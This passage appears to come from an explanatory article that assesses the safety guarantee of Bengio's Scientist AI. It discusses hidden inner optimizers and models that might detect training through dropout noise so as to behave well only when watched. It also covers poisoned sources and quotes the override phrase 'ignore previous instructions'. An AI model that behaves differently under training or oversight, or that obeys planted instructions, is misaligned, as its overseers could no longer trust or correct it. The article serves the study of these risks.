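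A hidden agent would also be a single cause of many errors. R_shell requires dangerous predictors to be rare even among random networks in a low-loss band, which are themselves very rare because random networks almost never predict well. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds in Bengio's description to 80,000 Hours, where he said the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialized network could do only by incredible luck. Nobody knows whether a capable network is more likely to contain scattered errors or one compact goal that coordinates them. Hubinger and colleagues faced the same uncertainty when they compared how simple different kinds of system are.

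The argument for a small C_bad is stronger. Consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident, through something that affects training, such as the slope of the loss. The accidental effect might not be small, however. Predicting people who make plans requires some ability to represent planning. If networks with this ability are more often dangerous than others with the same loss, training that favours the ability would raise C_bad without rewarding any harmful result.

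Researchers could look for this effect by comparing networks with equal losses to see whether features visible during training indicate which ones are dangerous. The paper also suggests searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. A tester sampling at random would have to examine about three billion predictors without finding a dangerous one to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a billion are dangerous.

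### Hidden optimizers and knowledge without words

Training might produce an inner optimizer, a part of the network that pursues its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that it could cause serious harm only by making many coordinated errors about safety. These errors would increase the loss, and among predictors with the same loss, few would have errors coordinated in this way. They require a minimum share of training questions to be about safety so that such errors affect the loss.

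The penalty could still be tiny, because a few bad errors among millions of questions barely change the average loss. The reply therefore depends on coordinated errors being rare, and that part of the case remains unproved.

A network may also have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Scientist AI addresses this by reasoning in ordinary sentences. The Explainer writes out the statements that bear on a question, the predictor assigns each one a probability, and those probabilities determine the final answer. A plausible rationale that doesn't support its conclusion makes the probabilities inconsistent, and the loss penalizes the inconsistency. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the component that generates arguments doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the predictor evaluates them. But that component could still mislead by leaving out a crucial statement.

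Bengio and colleagues admit that this solves only part of the problem, since a network could contain knowledge that it cannot express in words. They argue that such knowledge would be dangerous only if it led to visible scheming in the explanations or to a pattern of wrong answers about safety, so their bound would still apply. This is a reasonable way to limit the problem, but it makes the argument depend even more on the two unknown factors.

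Other LawZero research found that language models can recognize certain kinds of random noise in their own internal activity. One kind, dropout, is a common training technique, so LawZero raises the possibility that a model could use such noise to detect that it is in training. This is a reason for caution, because a hidden agent would need some sign of this sort to behave well only during training.

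### Harms outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only harm caused by the predictor's own misalignment. It excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and deliberate misuse of a predictor that works as intended. For example, if a dam has an unmeasured crack, the guarantee does not protect the people below it, because the posterior itself misses the hazard. More computing power would bring the predictor closer to the posterior, but better data would be needed to reveal the crack.

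The paper also leaves out cases where someone has manipulated the prior or the training data. Rewriting the sources helps a little. A planted document becomes evidence that somebody wrote it, and a sentence such as "ignore previous instructions" becomes a quotation instead of a command. But an attacker could corrupt the rewriting program, or influence so many sources that a false claim becomes the best explanation for them. The proof also doesn't cover malicious questions, groups of interacting predictors or agents built on top of the predictor.

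These limits are reasonable for a first theorem, but they narrow what it covers. A town could flood because a predictor schemed, because its data were poor, or because a saboteur asked it the right questions. The theorem makes only the first of these less likely.

### Building and criticizing Scientist AI

LawZero has published much more theory than test results. In the April interview, Bengio described two planned experiments. One would train small models (under 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. The other would further train an existing large model with Scientist AI's data and loss, to see whether it becomes more honest without losing ability. The second approach is much cheaper, but it loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. Measuring ability has already proved difficult. Bengio said that most of the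 open models LawZero had tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training of any kind, probably because their developers had fitted them to those tests.

In July, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail that estimates the risk that another company's AI is about to cause harm and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

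Wiblin's summary of the interview reports two criticisms, that the approach would be less technically solid in practice and that it may arrive too late to matter. Both are reasonable. Bengio estimated that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, and LawZero had by then raised about $35 million from philanthropists. Bengio answers that an early guardrail without the full guarantee would still reduce risk and gain time. That may be true, but its buyers would be relying on ordinary tests instead of the theorem.

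*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that the proposal doesn't account for the consequences of success and would run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on an earlier harm bound by Bengio and colleagues, makes the narrower point that a theorem about how a predictor learns cannot prevent anyone from building software around the predictor that turns it into an agent.

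LawZero intends to build such an agent itself. Bengio plans to use the predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and to choose actions based on those estimates. Like any search for the best-rated action, this favours actions that the predictor overrates, including those whose danger it most underestimates.

Bengio recognizes this problem. He proposes that the predictor estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and that the same network learn both to choose actions and to judge their harm. Developers could then keep the search away from cases where the harm estimates are unreliable. He told 80,000 Hours that similar mathematics would give the agent the same kind of guarantee. The 2026 paper doesn't prove this and leaves the safety of such agents to future work.
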